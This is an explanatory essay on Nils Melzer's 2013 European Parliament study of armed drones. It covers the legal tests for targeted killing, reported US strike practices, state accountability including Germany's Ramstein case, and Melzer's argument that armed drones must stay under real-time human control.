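# Nils Melzer's 2013 study for the European Parliament on drones and unmanned robots in warfare

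## What is the study, and who asked for it?

*Human Rights Implications of the Usage of Drones and Unmanned Robots in Warfare* is a legal study by Nils Melzer, an international lawyer who was then working in Geneva. The European Parliament published it in May 2013. Most of it concerns armed drones, which are unmanned aircraft that carry weapons, and particularly their use for targeted killing. In a targeted killing, a state deliberately kills a person whom it has selected in advance and does not hold in custody. The United States was carrying out such killings at the time in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia.

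The Parliament's Subcommittee on Human Rights, part of its Foreign Affairs Committee, requested the study. The Directorate-General for External Policies managed the work through its policy department, an in-house service that researches foreign affairs for members. The file number contains the year 2012, so the study was probably commissioned then. Melzer completed the text on 3 May 2013.

According to a disclaimer on the second page, the opinions are Melzer's alone and do not necessarily represent the Parliament's official position. Readers could easily miss this. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in its *Synopsis* (2013), called the text a "European Parliament report". The Parliament requested and published the study, but members never voted on its contents. In February 2014, they voted on a separate, non-binding resolution on armed drones.

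The study has 53 numbered pages. About forty contain the argument, and most of the rest list books, UN documents, cases and treaties. Melzer analysed treaties, court decisions (the largest group from the European Court of Human Rights) and published reports by governments, universities, research institutes and newspapers. He did no fieldwork, so he depended on other people's investigations for the facts of American strikes. He usually describes the practices he criticises as "reported", and his conclusions about them are conditional. He argues that the United States breaks the law in particular ways if it does what the press describes. He says he aims to set out the rules that would govern all countries' policies, not to assess any one country's policy in full, though he comes close to such an assessment when he measures the reported US practices against those rules.

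Melzer uses "human rights" broadly to mean the values in the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whichever branch of law protects them. This is why so much of his study on human rights deals with the law of war.

### The author

In 2013 Melzer was Senior Advisor and Senior Fellow at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and held the Swiss Chair of International Humanitarian Law at the Geneva Academy. From 1999 to 2011 he had worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as a field delegate and as a legal adviser at headquarters, according to the ICRC's profile page, *Nils Melzer*.

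When the Parliament commissioned the study, Melzer had already taken positions in the debates it covers in two earlier works. *Targeted Killing in International Law* (Oxford University Press, 2008) covers the same subject at book length, and in the study he refers readers to it for the full argument on several disputed points. He also wrote the ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009). The law of war forbids attacks on civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting, and the guidance addresses what counts as taking part. The legality of drone strikes on loosely organised groups, whose members live among civilians, can depend heavily on the answer. A New York University law journal published four critiques of the ICRC's position in 2010, together with the organisation's reply, and Melzer cites the exchange in a footnote.

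Melzer served as UN Special Rapporteur on torture from 2016 to 2022. In 2022, the ICRC appointed him its director of international law, policy and humanitarian diplomacy.

### Drone use in 2013

Armed forces had flown drones since before the Second World War, mostly for surveillance, but Melzer regards their systematic use to kill chosen individuals in other countries as new.

By 2012 the US Department of Defense had some 7,000 drones, armed and unarmed. Melzer takes this figure from *Living Under Drones*, a 2012 report by the law schools of Stanford and New York University. The drones made roughly 20,000 flights a year, according to the department's own planning document. In a separate campaign, the CIA carried out about 350 attacks in Pakistan from 2004 to 2012 and killed between 2,000 and 3,000 people, according to the New America Foundation, a research institute. Melzer cites its count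 along with data from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London.

He warns that some of these numbers are uncertain. The most uncertain is the civilian share of the dead, for which he collected estimates ranging from 20 to 90 per cent. *Targeted Killing, Unmanned Aerial Vehicles and EU Policy* (Bhuta, Kreß and colleagues, 2013), a set of expert papers to which Melzer also contributed, gives a total of over 3,000 dead in more than 400 strikes since 2001, mostly in Pakistan, and mentions an estimate of about 900 civilians killed by late 2012. Those figures would make civilians somewhat under a third of the dead, which is far below 90 per cent but well above the US government's claim that it had killed almost none. The totals agree with Melzer's, but both publications rely on the same two trackers, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

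Melzer also writes that about 50 states either had drones or were developing or buying them. This number needs more caution than the others because it includes unarmed surveillance aircraft and comes from a paper that the International Institute for Strategic Studies published in May 2009, four years before his study. Far fewer states had taken part in armed strikes. Besides the United States, Melzer names Israel, the United Kingdom, Australia and Germany as having conducted or contributed to them.

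The drones of the time could not compete with a modern air force. In December 2002 a US Predator exchanged missiles with an Iraqi fighter jet and was shot down. Drones worked well against armed groups without air defences, in places where the attacking state had no troops on the ground. In those places it is also hardest to establish who the target is, whether a war is going on, and whether the local government has agreed to the strike.

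### The hearing of 25 April 2013

According to the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, Barbara Lochbihler announced a hearing on the US drone programme after a briefing in Brussels in March 2013. Lochbihler, a German Green, chaired the human rights subcommittee, which held the hearing jointly with the Subcommittee on Security and Defence on 25 April. Melzer presented the study there and finished the text eight days later.

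Four other experts spoke, according to the Council of the European Union's *Summary record of the meeting of the European Parliament Subcommittee* (2013). The first was Ben Emmerson, the UN special rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights. The second was Hilary Stauffer of Reprieve, a legal charity in London; EU Reporter lists her as its deputy director in an article on another hearing. The third was a "Mr Grand", whose affiliation the record doesn't give. The fourth was a "Dr O'Connor" of the University of Notre Dame. This was probably Mary Ellen O'Connell, an international lawyer there, since the record also misspells Melzer's and Stauffer's names.

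The speakers disagreed about drones as a weapon. Emmerson thought they could be very precise, often more so than a manned F-16, but he worried about the choice of targets. He argued that so many names had come off the al-Qaeda blacklist since 2009 that the list used for the killings was clearly fallible, which raised serious ethical concerns.

Stauffer described the physical and psychological harm to people living under the drone flights and said that only 2 to 3 per cent of those killed were high-level targets. The Notre Dame speaker accused US government lawyers of trying to justify the strikes instead of assessing them impartially. Grand would accept strikes outside armed conflict in truly exceptional circumstances, but he and Emmerson stressed that Pakistan had not consented to the strikes on its territory. Melzer wanted the United States to disclose the criteria it used, and told members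 that new treaty negotiations were not the first concern.

Six members supported the idea of a resolution. Charles Tannock, a British Conservative, objected that al-Qaeda did not respect humanitarian law and that the United States had no other means of fighting it. A representative of the EU's diplomatic service conceded that the EU had no formal position on drones. One panellist, writing a week later in HuffPost UK's *The EU Needs a United Front on Drones*, predicted that the EU would act out of self-interest sooner than on principle, because European states were already facing consequences for their part in earlier CIA operations. Poland faced a case at the European Court of Human Rights, and Britain had paid £2.2 million to a Libyan dissident. The European Parliament's *Joint motion for a resolution* (2014) cites both the hearing and the study.

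### Three bodies of law

Melzer treats Pakistan's refusal of consent and the identity of the dead as separate legal problems. The first falls under the UN Charter, which protects the state on whose territory the attack happens, and the second under human rights law and humanitarian law, which protect the person under attack.

Human rights law limits what a state may do to individuals in both war and peace. The relevant right here is the right to life, which the main UN treaty on civil and political rights frames as a ban on "arbitrary" killing. That word needs a special meaning in battle, because soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers. The International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the right to life continues in wartime, but that the law of armed conflict determines which killings in hostilities are arbitrary. Melzer applies stricter law enforcement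 standards, which derive mainly from human rights law, to force used outside hostilities, even in a country at war.

Most human rights treaties protect only people within a state's "jurisdiction", and it is unclear whether firing a missile at someone from a drone brings that person within it. In the *Alejandre* case (1999), the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights held Cuba responsible for violating the right to life when its military aircraft shot down two small private planes in international airspace. In *Bankovic* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights found no jurisdiction over the victims of NATO's bombing of a television station in Belgrade, because NATO did not control the territory. Melzer suggests that the difference may lie in the type of operation, and that killing a selected individual is more likely to establish jurisdiction than a large bombardment. He admits that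 the question remains open.

Melzer then argues that the lawfulness of a strike does not depend on jurisdiction, which determines whether a treaty body may hear a complaint. The ban on arbitrary killing also exists in customary law, which grows out of the general practice of states, and as a general principle of law, so it binds every state everywhere. This argument does little for a victim's family that can find no court to apply the ban.

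Humanitarian law governs conduct only in armed conflict. A single use of force between states is enough to create one, including a drone strike on another state's territory without its consent. A conflict between a state and an armed group exists only if the violence is intense enough and the group is organised enough. Until there is enough evidence of both, Melzer presumes that law enforcement standards apply. He notes that governments misjudge this in both directions. Mexico recognised no armed conflict, although it had reportedly sent more than 50,000 troops against drug traffickers, with thousands of casualties. The United States, in its "war on terror", tended to treat any counter-terrorism operation as falling under the law of war. Melzer accepts that a state can be in an armed conflict with a transnational group but finds it hard to judge how far al-Qaeda and its affiliates formed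 a coherent military organisation.

In Melzer's view, once a conflict exists, humanitarian law applies wherever the parties fight, with no general territorial limit. He does not consider this a licence for worldwide war, because preventing wars from spreading is the role of other law, chiefly the UN Charter.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits force between states. A state that strikes on foreign soil needs the consent of the government there, UN Security Council authorisation, or a valid claim of self-defence. Lawyers traditionally confined self-defence to attacks by other states. Melzer sees growing acceptance since 11 September 2001 that it also covers attacks by armed groups, and that a state unable or unwilling to stop such a group may have to tolerate necessary and proportionate strikes on its territory. Claus Kreß, a law professor at Cologne, takes a similar view in the collection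 by Bhuta and colleagues, though he calls it controversial. He adds that the mere presence of a group's members in a third country does not give the victim state a right to strike them there.

A strike abroad must respect the protections of both the state where it takes place and the person targeted. If a government invites the strike, it does not breach the Charter, but the attacker must still justify killing that particular person. An attack on a legitimate military target can also wrong the country where he is staying. Melzer's example is Israel's killing of the Palestinian leader Abu Jihad in Tunis in 1988, which the Security Council condemned as an act of aggression. Kreß likewise insists on "cumulative justification". He cites the study but draws mainly on his own work from 1995 and 2010, so his agreement is partly independent.

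Melzer discusses the territorial state's position only as context. He makes no finding on whether the CIA's strikes violated Pakistan's sovereignty.

### The five chapters

The first chapter surveys drones and other military robots and how much they could do without an operator. The second sets out the three bodies of law. The third, the longest at about fifteen pages, gives the tests for a lawful strike, applies them to reported US practice, and explains why armed drones must stay under human control. The fourth, on accountability, covers when a state is responsible for its own strikes or for helping with another state's, when it must investigate and compensate, and which international courts might hear a case. The fifth lists the unsettled legal questions and, in under three pages, gives Melzer's recommendations for EU policy.

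## When does the study find a drone strike lawful?

Suppose a state believes that a man in another country belongs to an armed group that has bombed its cities, and it wants to kill him in a drone strike. Under Melzer's tests, the state must justify using force in that country and, separately, killing this man. If he is a legitimate military target in an armed conflict, the law of hostilities applies. If he is not, or if the state cannot tell, the much stricter law enforcement standards apply.

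### Force on another state's territory

The host government's consent to a strike on its territory may be open or tacit, as long as it is genuine. Without consent or Security Council authorisation, the state launching the strike has to claim self-defence, even though its attacker was an armed group and not the host government.

Melzer sees growing acceptance that self-defence covers this situation when the host government is unable or unwilling to stop the group. In support, he cites two resolutions that the Security Council passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He also cites the *Caroline* incident of 1837, in which British forces crossed into the United States to act against rebels who threatened British rule in Canada. The letters the two governments exchanged afterwards still shape the conditions for self-defence.

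This is weak support for the "unable or unwilling" test. The resolutions affirm a right of self-defence but don't mention the test, and Melzer lists self-defence against armed groups among the contentious questions in his last chapter. In 2013, a state using the test to justify a strike was relying on a trend in opinion.

### Does the armed conflict reach the village?

The state must next show that it is in an armed conflict with the group. If it is, Melzer would apply humanitarian law to the strike even if the fighting were a thousand kilometres from the village. In his view, humanitarian law applies wherever hostilities take place, and other law limits where wars may be fought. A few humanitarian rules have geographical limits, such as those on occupied territory. The rest cover hostilities on the high seas, in cyberspace and in neutral countries, provided that the attack is connected to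 the conflict.

Melzer's view gives the man in the village and his neighbours the protections of humanitarian law, but it also lets the attacker target the man under rules made for battle in a place where there is no battle. The ICRC took a narrower position in a 2015 report. It argued that a conflict does not spread to an outside country just because a fighter moves there, so law enforcement standards should govern force against him in that country. On that view, the attacker in this example could not rely on the law of hostilities.

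### If the man is a military target

Under the principle of distinction, a state may attack members of an organised armed group, but it may attack civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Villagers may feed or shelter the group, or sympathise with it, without losing their protection from attack. Melzer adds that "terrorist", "militant" and "jihadist" are not legal categories for targeting. He also warns that informants may supply false intelligence in the hope of getting a rival killed.

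Precaution requires the attackers to do everything feasible to check who the man is and who is near him. Soldiers under fire may have only seconds for this, but drone crews often track a person for days or weeks, so Melzer expects more of them. If doubt remains after these checks, the attackers must presume that the man is a civilian. The law forgives an honest mistake, but Melzer holds that the mistaken belief must also have been reasonable in the circumstances.

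Proportionality sets no fixed ratio of civilian to military deaths. Killing a capable commander or a rare technical specialist can justify more incidental harm than killing an ordinary fighter, though a person's military value may fall if he loses his position. Melzer also applies the principle to whole campaigns. He thinks a state risks acting disproportionately if it keeps killing leaders and endangering civilians with no realistic prospect of ending the conflict.

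From these principles he derives five conditions, and a strike must meet all of them:

- The attackers must aim at a legitimate military target.
- They must plan and conduct the attack so as to avoid mistakes and incidental harm to protected people and objects.
- They must suspend it if the target is *hors de combat* (out of the fight through wounds, surrender or capture), or if they have to expect excessive incidental harm.
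- They must not use prohibited weapons.
- They must use no more force than they actually need for a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances.

### If he is not, or if doubt remains

Outside hostilities, a drone strike must aim to prevent an unlawful threat to human life and must be strictly necessary for that purpose. The state must plan, prepare and conduct it so as to minimise lethal force, including against the target. National law must also regulate these strikes in line with international law. Melzer accepts that a strike could be lawful under these conditions, but only in "very exceptional circumstances".

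Strict necessity means there is no realistic prospect of capturing the man or stopping him without killing him. Lawyers generally take it to require an imminent threat as well, but they disagree about what "imminent" means. On a narrow reading, the man must be about to attack. Melzer considers this unworkable against groups that plan in secret and strike by surprise. Following the American law professor Robert Chesney, he would also allow force when it is probably the last chance to prevent an attack, even if the attack is some way off.

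For Melzer, the threat must already exist, so a state may not kill someone because he might become dangerous. The killing must also have a realistic chance of averting the threat. It would be arbitrary if other members of the group would carry out the planned attack on schedule anyway. A state may never kill someone as punishment without a trial.

The limits are sensible but would be hard for outsiders to enforce. People who hide from drones are hard to find again, so an attacker can plausibly call almost any sighting the last chance to strike. Only the attacker holds the intelligence that could prove otherwise. Melzer insists on safeguards against error and abuse, and lists the meaning of imminence among the questions states still have to settle.

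Proportionality is also stricter here, because the attacker must weigh the harm to the target as well as to bystanders. Melzer discusses the European Court of Human Rights' judgment on the 2002 Moscow theatre siege, in which Russian forces used a gas that killed 125 hostages. The Court did not find this disproportionate, partly because the gas left the hostages a high chance of survival, and it contrasted the gas with bombs and missiles. By that reasoning, a missile strike among known bystanders is very hard to defend. Melzer does not call every such strike unlawful, however. He thinks human rights law might allow a state to shoot down a hijacked airliner that terrorists are using as a weapon, although Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a law permitting this in 2006.

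### Three reported US practices

Melzer tests three reported American practices against both sets of rules, and all of them fail under both.

Signature strikes are attacks on unidentified people whose behaviour, contacts or other characteristics suggest that they are militants. Melzer objects that, in hostilities, this practice replaces the presumption of civilian status with suspicion, and may be a war crime if it leads to the deliberate targeting of civilians. Outside hostilities, a general belief about a type of person cannot show that killing a particular individual is strictly necessary. Kevin Jon Heller, whose article on the practice Melzer cites, was less categorical. He concluded that some signature strikes clearly comply with the principle of distinction, while others violate it or require evidence that the United States was unlikely to have. Lawfulness therefore depends largely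 on the signature, since firing a mortar is stronger evidence that someone is a lawful target than travelling with armed men.

According to a May 2012 *New York Times* article that Melzer cites, the United States also presumed that all men of fighting age near a target were combatants, unless intelligence gathered after the strike proved otherwise. Melzer argues that this presumption removes these men from the proportionality assessment, exposes them to death without any check on who they are, and may lead to war crimes if the civilian harm is excessive. He adds that it violates their right to life outside hostilities. However, he first describes the practice as a way of counting casualties and later treats it as a rule for deciding whether to strike. Officials who count the dead this way may well plan strikes the same way, but he cites no separate evidence that they did.

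The counting method helps to explain why estimates of civilian deaths in Pakistan ranged from 20 to 90 per cent of those killed. The CIA was reportedly convinced that it had killed more than 600 militants and no civilians since May 2010, which Melzer attributes to flawed criteria. The 90 per cent estimate is also doubtful, because he takes it from Daniel Byman's July 2009 article for the Brookings Institution, which predates the many strikes of the following three years.

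Melzer's firmest condemnation is of follow-up strikes, which hit the wounded survivors of a first attack and sometimes their rescuers. He accepts that a drone cannot take prisoners and that the law permits surprise attacks on people who have no chance to surrender. But a wounded fighter who is out of action is no longer a lawful target, whether or not anyone can capture him, and deliberately attacking him or his rescuers is a war crime in any armed conflict. Outside hostilities, a follow-up strike fails the tests of necessity, proportionality and precaution. The facts about these strikes are less certain than the law because Melzer takes them from the *Living Under Drones* report.

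### Brennan's standards

In 2012 John Brennan, President Obama's counter-terrorism adviser, gave the first fairly detailed public account of how the United States chose its targets. Melzer summarises the standards. The target had to be a member of al-Qaeda or an associated force and pose a significant threat to US interests. Capture had to be impossible or too risky. Officials had to be highly confident that they had identified the target correctly and that no innocent civilians would be harmed "except in the rarest of circumstances". Brennan said that several departments reviewed each decision and that committees of Congress oversaw the programme, but he would not disclose how officials identified individuals.

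Melzer calls this process "exemplary", provided that Brennan described it accurately. The threat requirement is stricter than the law of hostilities, under which a state may attack an enemy fighter who poses no particular threat at that moment. Melzer would withdraw the praise if officials interpreted the standards as permitting the three reported practices.

Melzer's praise for the policy's restraint also applies only within an armed conflict. He finds that outside hostilities, being an "operational leader" or having unusual skills does not justify killing anyone. Lethal force must be the only way to avert an ongoing or imminent threat to human life. A threat to "US interests" is a much looser standard, so the same policy could be unlawful in a country where there is no armed conflict.

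### Must soldiers capture when they safely can?

The requirement to use no more force than necessary against a lawful military target is the most disputed of Melzer's five conditions. In the 2010 exchange over the ICRC's guidance, W. Hays Parks, a former Pentagon lawyer, argued that no treaty obliges soldiers to use the least harmful means against enemy fighters, who may be attacked until they surrender or are otherwise out of action. He also argued that the ban on unnecessary suffering restricts the weapons soldiers use but does not require them to wound or capture when they could kill. He thought the ICRC had brought police rules into combat, where soldiers have neither the time nor the training to apply them.

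Melzer agrees that humanitarian law contains no general duty to "capture rather than kill", but says it contains no express right to kill either. He says it only withholds protection from certain people, which does not entitle their enemies to kill them "without any further considerations". He cites the British military manual, which defines military necessity as allowing only the force required to defeat the enemy with the minimum loss of life and resources. The Israeli High Court reached a similar conclusion in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings.

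Melzer argues that military necessity limits each individual attack, while Parks argues that the treaties already took it into account when they set out who may be attacked. The treaty text supports Parks, since it contains no such limit on individual attacks. Melzer's view is more persuasive in an extreme case, such as an unarmed fighter asleep in a town that the attacking army controls.

The heated dispute over whether the law requires an attempt at capture has limited bearing on drone strikes. Melzer concedes that such an attempt would almost always involve significant risk in the places where the United States was using drones, so the law would not require one. He adds that a civilian does not become a lawful target just because capture is impossible.

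### Can the victim's family bring a case?

A family with a strong claim may still have no international body that can hear it, because the law on jurisdiction is unsettled. The European Court refused to hear the victims' case in *Bankovic*, while the Inter-American Commission ruled against Cuba in *Alejandre*. The Commission applied the American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man, which does not use the word "jurisdiction". The absence of that word is a simpler explanation for the different results than Melzer's distinction between killing selected individuals and bombing on a large scale.

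Later judgments of the European Court of Human Rights have nevertheless come partly closer to Melzer's view. In *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), the Court found that deaths during the active fighting of the 2008 war fell outside Russia's jurisdiction because of the "context of chaos". In *Carter v. Russia*, the same year, it held Russia responsible for poisoning the former intelligence officer Alexander Litvinenko in London, where Russia controlled no territory. The Court stressed that the attackers had physical power over Litvinenko and were close to him. A drone strike, like the poisoning, targets a single victim, but the operator may be thousands of kilometres away. In July 2025, in a case brought by Ukraine and the Netherlands, the Court went further and found that the victims of Russia's planned attacks across Ukraine were within Russia's jurisdiction.

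The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty on civil and political rights, took a broader view in its General Comment 36 of 2018. It said a state's duties extend to people outside any territory it controls if its military activities affect their right to life in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. A missile aimed at a named man plainly does so. However, the comment is not binding. The United States denies that the treaty governs its conduct abroad, has not accepted the Committee's procedure for individual complaints, and is not a party to the European Convention. Families of people killed by American drones can petition the Inter-American Commission, but it can only make recommendations.

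### The duty to investigate

Melzer holds that states must investigate killings by their own forces, even in war, and that failing to do so can violate the right to life. The investigation must be prompt, thorough, impartial and independent of the people involved, and the victim's relatives must have some access to it. He also endorses the argument that parties to a conflict must record every civilian casualty, since a state can hardly investigate deaths it has not recorded. If the strike was unlawful, the state owes reparation, which can include compensation.

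Melzer exempts attacks on undisputed military targets from investigation, because they are presumed lawful under the law of hostilities. The exemption does not apply if something casts doubt on the attack, such as heavy civilian losses. When the target was only a suspected militant, he always requires an investigation. This would cover every signature strike, but he does not say who decides whether a target's status is disputed. A government that labels the dead as combatants by default could exempt most of its strikes.

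In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had a duty to investigate a 2009 air strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, and had fulfilled it. A German colonel had ordered the strike, which killed many civilians.

### States that help, and the Ramstein judgment

A state that helps with another state's unlawful strikes can also be responsible under the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which Melzer relies on. The helper must know the facts that make the strikes unlawful and intend to facilitate the strikes. Its help must contribute significantly but need not be essential. Believing the strikes were legal is no defence. Melzer concludes that states become responsible if they knowingly provide personnel, logistics or targeting intelligence for drone strikes "widely regarded" as unlawful. This is slightly too broad, since the articles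 require the assisted act to be unlawful, and wide criticism does not prove that it is.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a related question on 15 July 2025. On 29 August 2012, a US drone strike in the Yemeni village of Khashamer killed a Muslim cleric, a policeman and three suspected al-Qaeda members. The cleric's relatives sued Germany in 2014 because the United States relays drone signals through its air base at Ramstein. The Earth's curvature prevents a direct radio link between the United States and Yemen, so the pilot's commands travel to Ramstein by cable and continue by satellite, according to the broadcaster DW's *US drone war* (2025). US forces told the German defence ministry about the planned relay station in 2010 and 2011, and the ministry raised no objection.

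The lower courts disagreed. The law professors Frau and Brunner write in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* (2026) that a court in Münster ordered the government in 2019 to ensure that the base's use for strikes in Yemen complied with international law. The Federal Administrative Court overturned that order in 2020. The government said Washington had repeatedly assured it that no one launched, controlled or commanded drone missions from Germany, according to *Top German Court Allows US Air Base Facility to Support Drone Attacks* (2025).

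The Constitutional Court held that the German constitution can oblige the government to protect foreigners abroad from another state's violations of international law. This duty arises only if there is a sufficient link to German state authority and a serious risk that the other state will systematically violate the rules that protect life. The judges thought the relay station appeared to provide the link, according to the extracts in Alpmann Schmidt's *Schutzpflicht der Bundesrepublik Deutschland gegenüber im Ausland lebenden Ausländern* (2025), a case note for law students. But they found no serious risk of systematic violations, so the relatives lost. They did not decide whether the American assurances would have been enough.

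The court's reasoning depended on who counts as a military target. The United States claims that it may attack anyone who belongs to an armed group, whether formally or by function. The ICRC, whose guidance Melzer wrote, holds that people lose protection from attack by participating directly in hostilities. The court did not choose between these views, but it agreed with the German government that the American one was legally tenable. Ermert reports in *Ramstein landmark ruling* that the judges also held that a high number of civilian deaths could not by itself show systematic violations. Paulina Starski, a law professor at Freiburg, objected on German television that attackers who do not know whom they are hitting must assume the person is a civilian. Melzer applies the same presumption to signature strikes.

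The judges applied a duty under the German constitution, so they did not decide whether Germany had unlawfully assisted the United States under international law. Their test is still much easier on the assisting government than Melzer's. In his account, a government that knows the facts cannot excuse itself with a mistaken view of the law. Under the German test, a mistaken but tenable view can defeat the claim, and isolated violations are not enough to support one. But the court accepted that providing infrastructure can create responsibility towards people in another country, which many governments would not concede.

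The court returned to the subject in February 2026, when it declined to hear a complaint by a Palestinian man from Gaza against German licences for arms exports to Israel. It held that the existing licensing rules fulfilled the state's general duty to protect, and did not examine whether there was a serious risk of systematic violations. In *Discretion Without Limits* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Lilian Löwenbrück and Alina Pucko criticise the judges for treating the existence of rules as proof that they work. They are lawyers at the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, which supported the complainants in both cases.

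## Why does the study require human control of armed drones?

Every condition for a lawful strike requires a judgement about the target, people nearby or the harm the attack would cause. In 2013, drone operators and commanders made these judgements. Melzer argues that people must continue to make them, because a drone that chose and attacked targets by itself would be an unlawful weapon. His argument depends on what machines can do, which has changed a good deal since he wrote.

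### Three classes of weapon

Melzer sorts robotic weapons by how much direct control a person has over the attack. A human-controlled weapon may navigate, detect targets and guide its missile to them, but it cannot attack until its operator gives the order. A human-supervised weapon can carry out the whole targeting process alone, but an operator watches and can override it. An autonomous weapon searches for, identifies, selects and attacks targets without anyone controlling it in real time.

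Melzer further divides autonomous weapons by the environment in which they can find and attack targets without an operator. "Automated" weapons can do so only in a fairly restricted, predefined and controlled environment, while "fully autonomous" weapons can do so in an open and unpredictable one. Under this definition, a fully autonomous weapon need not be accurate or intelligent.

Taranis, a British jet-powered prototype, was meant to fly a programmed route to a distant area and search for targets there. Mission commanders had to verify each target and authorise each attack, so Taranis was human-controlled. The X-47B, a fighter-sized prototype that Northrop Grumman developed for the US Navy, was more independent in the air. It was meant to show that a drone could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier without a pilot, and its operator only supervised the mission with basic commands.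 Melzer's classes depend on who controls the attack, so this independence does not make the X-47B an autonomous weapon in his sense. It had room for weapons, but he describes no ability to choose targets.

The same weapon can be human-controlled in one mode and autonomous in another. In 2010 South Korea deployed the SGR-1, a stationary sentry gun, along its border with North Korea. The gun can detect people 3 km away by day and 1.5 km away by night, and can ask them for a password. It is human-controlled when it fires its rubber bullets or machine gun only with authorisation from operators in a command centre. It reportedly also has an automatic mode in which it fires without authorisation. In that mode it would be autonomous, though probably only "automated", because it guards a fixed strip of land.

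Phalanx, which the US Navy introduced in the 1980s, shoots down missiles and aircraft approaching a ship. C-RAM protects bases on land from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Humans supervise both systems in theory, but the systems have to react so quickly that in practice they work as automated weapons.

### From the weapons test to human control

A weapon can be unlawful in itself, or someone can use a lawful weapon unlawfully. Melzer judges the weapon itself by whether it can be used in compliance with humanitarian law in the normal circumstances it was designed for. States must carry out this kind of legal review before they adopt any new weapon.

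No treaty bans drones as such, with or without an operator, although treaties ban some weapons that a drone could carry, such as poison. Melzer therefore considers two general prohibitions. The first covers weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and he sees no reason to think that drones do. The second covers indiscriminate weapons, which are liable to hit military targets and civilians alike because their user cannot aim them at a specific military target or cannot limit their effects as the law requires.

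Remotely operated drones pass this test because operators can aim them at a specific target and can, in principle, limit the damage. If a strike unlawfully kills civilians, Melzer blames the people who planned and conducted it, since the technology allowed them to obey the law. He can therefore condemn signature strikes without concluding that the drones themselves are illegal.

Melzer concludes that a drone without a human operator would be an "inherently indiscriminate weapon system", which humanitarian law prohibits. No drone in service in 2013 could, on its own, reliably tell civilians from lawful targets, take precautions against mistakes, or judge whether the expected civilian harm was excessive. Some systems could recognise certain military objects, such as enemy weapons, but he argues that someone would still have to weigh the harm to people nearby before an attack, and that only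 a human operator could do so.

Much of this reasoning also counts against human-supervised drones. They would have the same difficulty identifying targets, and the supervisor might have only a few seconds to assess a complex decision without understanding the data behind it. Melzer calls such systems only potentially "problematic", but he concludes that any use of force by armed drones should remain under an operator's "real-time control", which requires more than the power to veto an attack.

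### The empty desert

Melzer acknowledges in a footnote that William Boothby, a former legal officer in Britain's Royal Air Force, disagreed. Boothby argued in a 2012 article in the ICRC's journal, *Some legal challenges posed by remote attack*, that autonomous attacks could be lawful in narrowly defined circumstances.

Boothby imagines a drone that can recognise military objects such as tanks and artillery pieces but cannot judge proportionality. He thinks its users may be able to judge it before take-off by studying civilian movements in the search area and estimating the harm from attacking that type of target there, in the planned period and with the weapons on board. This might satisfy the law in a desert, a remote steppe or a distant stretch of sea, but not in a crowded city, where launching the drone would therefore be unlawful. Boothby also ruled out autonomous attacks on people for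 the time being, because he knew of no technology that could tell soldiers from civilians.

Melzer objects to armed drones operating without human control even when the target is a large military formation in a desert or at sea. Even with no civilians present, the drone could not recognise enemies whom the law protects, such as medics, chaplains, the wounded and those who are surrendering. This is a good objection if the target is a tank, because a drone that recognised only the tank would fire even if the crew were climbing out with their hands up. The objection has little force if the target is an unattended radar, because there is no crew to harm.

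Artillery also poses a difficulty, because gunners who shell a distant position often cannot see whether a wounded man is lying there, yet artillery is a lawful weapon. Melzer could reply that the gunners chose the position, whereas nobody chooses the particular object that a searching drone will hit. But this is an objection to the lack of human choice, and it would apply even if the drone could recognise a wounded man.

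Melzer's own test is only whether a weapon can comply in the circumstances it was designed for. A drone built solely to attack radars in uninhabited areas might pass. His finding that drones without an operator are "inherently indiscriminate" is convincing for those that hunt people in villages, but it is too broad to apply to every such drone. He is more cautious in his last chapter, where he lists the permissible level of autonomy among the questions states still have to settle.

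*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) objects more generally that critics are wrong to call autonomous weapons inherently indiscriminate, because the principle of distinction regulates how people use weapons, not the weapons themselves. This objection only partly applies to Melzer, who relies on a specific rule against attacks with weapons that nobody can aim properly. Still, he condemns drones "used in a fully autonomous mode", and the people who deploy them decide whether and where to use that mode.

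### Weapons that already fire without an order

Automatic defence systems such as C-RAM are hard to reconcile with a general requirement of human control. The British defence ministry acknowledged that people have too little time to start a response to incoming fire. It argued that the damage C-RAM prevents in automatic mode justifies any expected collateral damage. Melzer concludes that meaningful supervision is impossible. He warns that civilians could suffer if armed forces use such systems where they cannot control the effects, but he does not call the systems unlawful.

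Melzer requires human control only for armed drones, so he does not contradict himself. However, the ministry defends C-RAM with a proportionality judgement that people made in advance for a whole class of attacks. Boothby would justify a drone over a desert in the same way. If such a judgement is acceptable for C-RAM, the law does not always require someone to approve each shot.

The defence systems are tolerable mostly because of what they target and where they operate. An incoming mortar round is never a civilian, and few civilians are near a warship at sea. Sari (2026) notes that armed forces have so far used such systems mainly in these conditions, and expects machine learning to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of target and more places. Phalanx had already moved a little in this direction by 2013, when newer versions could also engage speedboats and helicopters, which civilians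 also use.

### If the machines improve

Melzer says drones need human control "for the foreseeable future" and that only a technological leap could change this. If a drone could one day distinguish civilians from lawful targets, take precautions and judge proportionality as well as a trained crew, his argument against using it without human control would no longer apply.

An objection based on human dignity would still apply after any such improvement. On this view, it is wrong to leave the killing of a person to a machine, however accurate, because nobody has considered whether that person should die. A Geneva Academy briefing on autonomous weapons begins with a related point from the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou. If the decision to kill is purely automatic, he writes, the victim is the only human being who can be identified as the direct cause of death.

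The two approaches reach different conclusions if machines make fewer mistakes than people. Melzer's reasoning would then permit autonomous drones, and might even favour them. Someone who objects on grounds of dignity would have to insist on human control even if more civilians died as a result, which is hard to defend to the civilians' families. But Melzer's approach has a practical weakness, because it gives governments a reason to keep developing the weapons until they meet his standard. He recommends that states discuss "ethical reservations" along with legal limits, which leaves room for moral objections, but he does not develop any himself.

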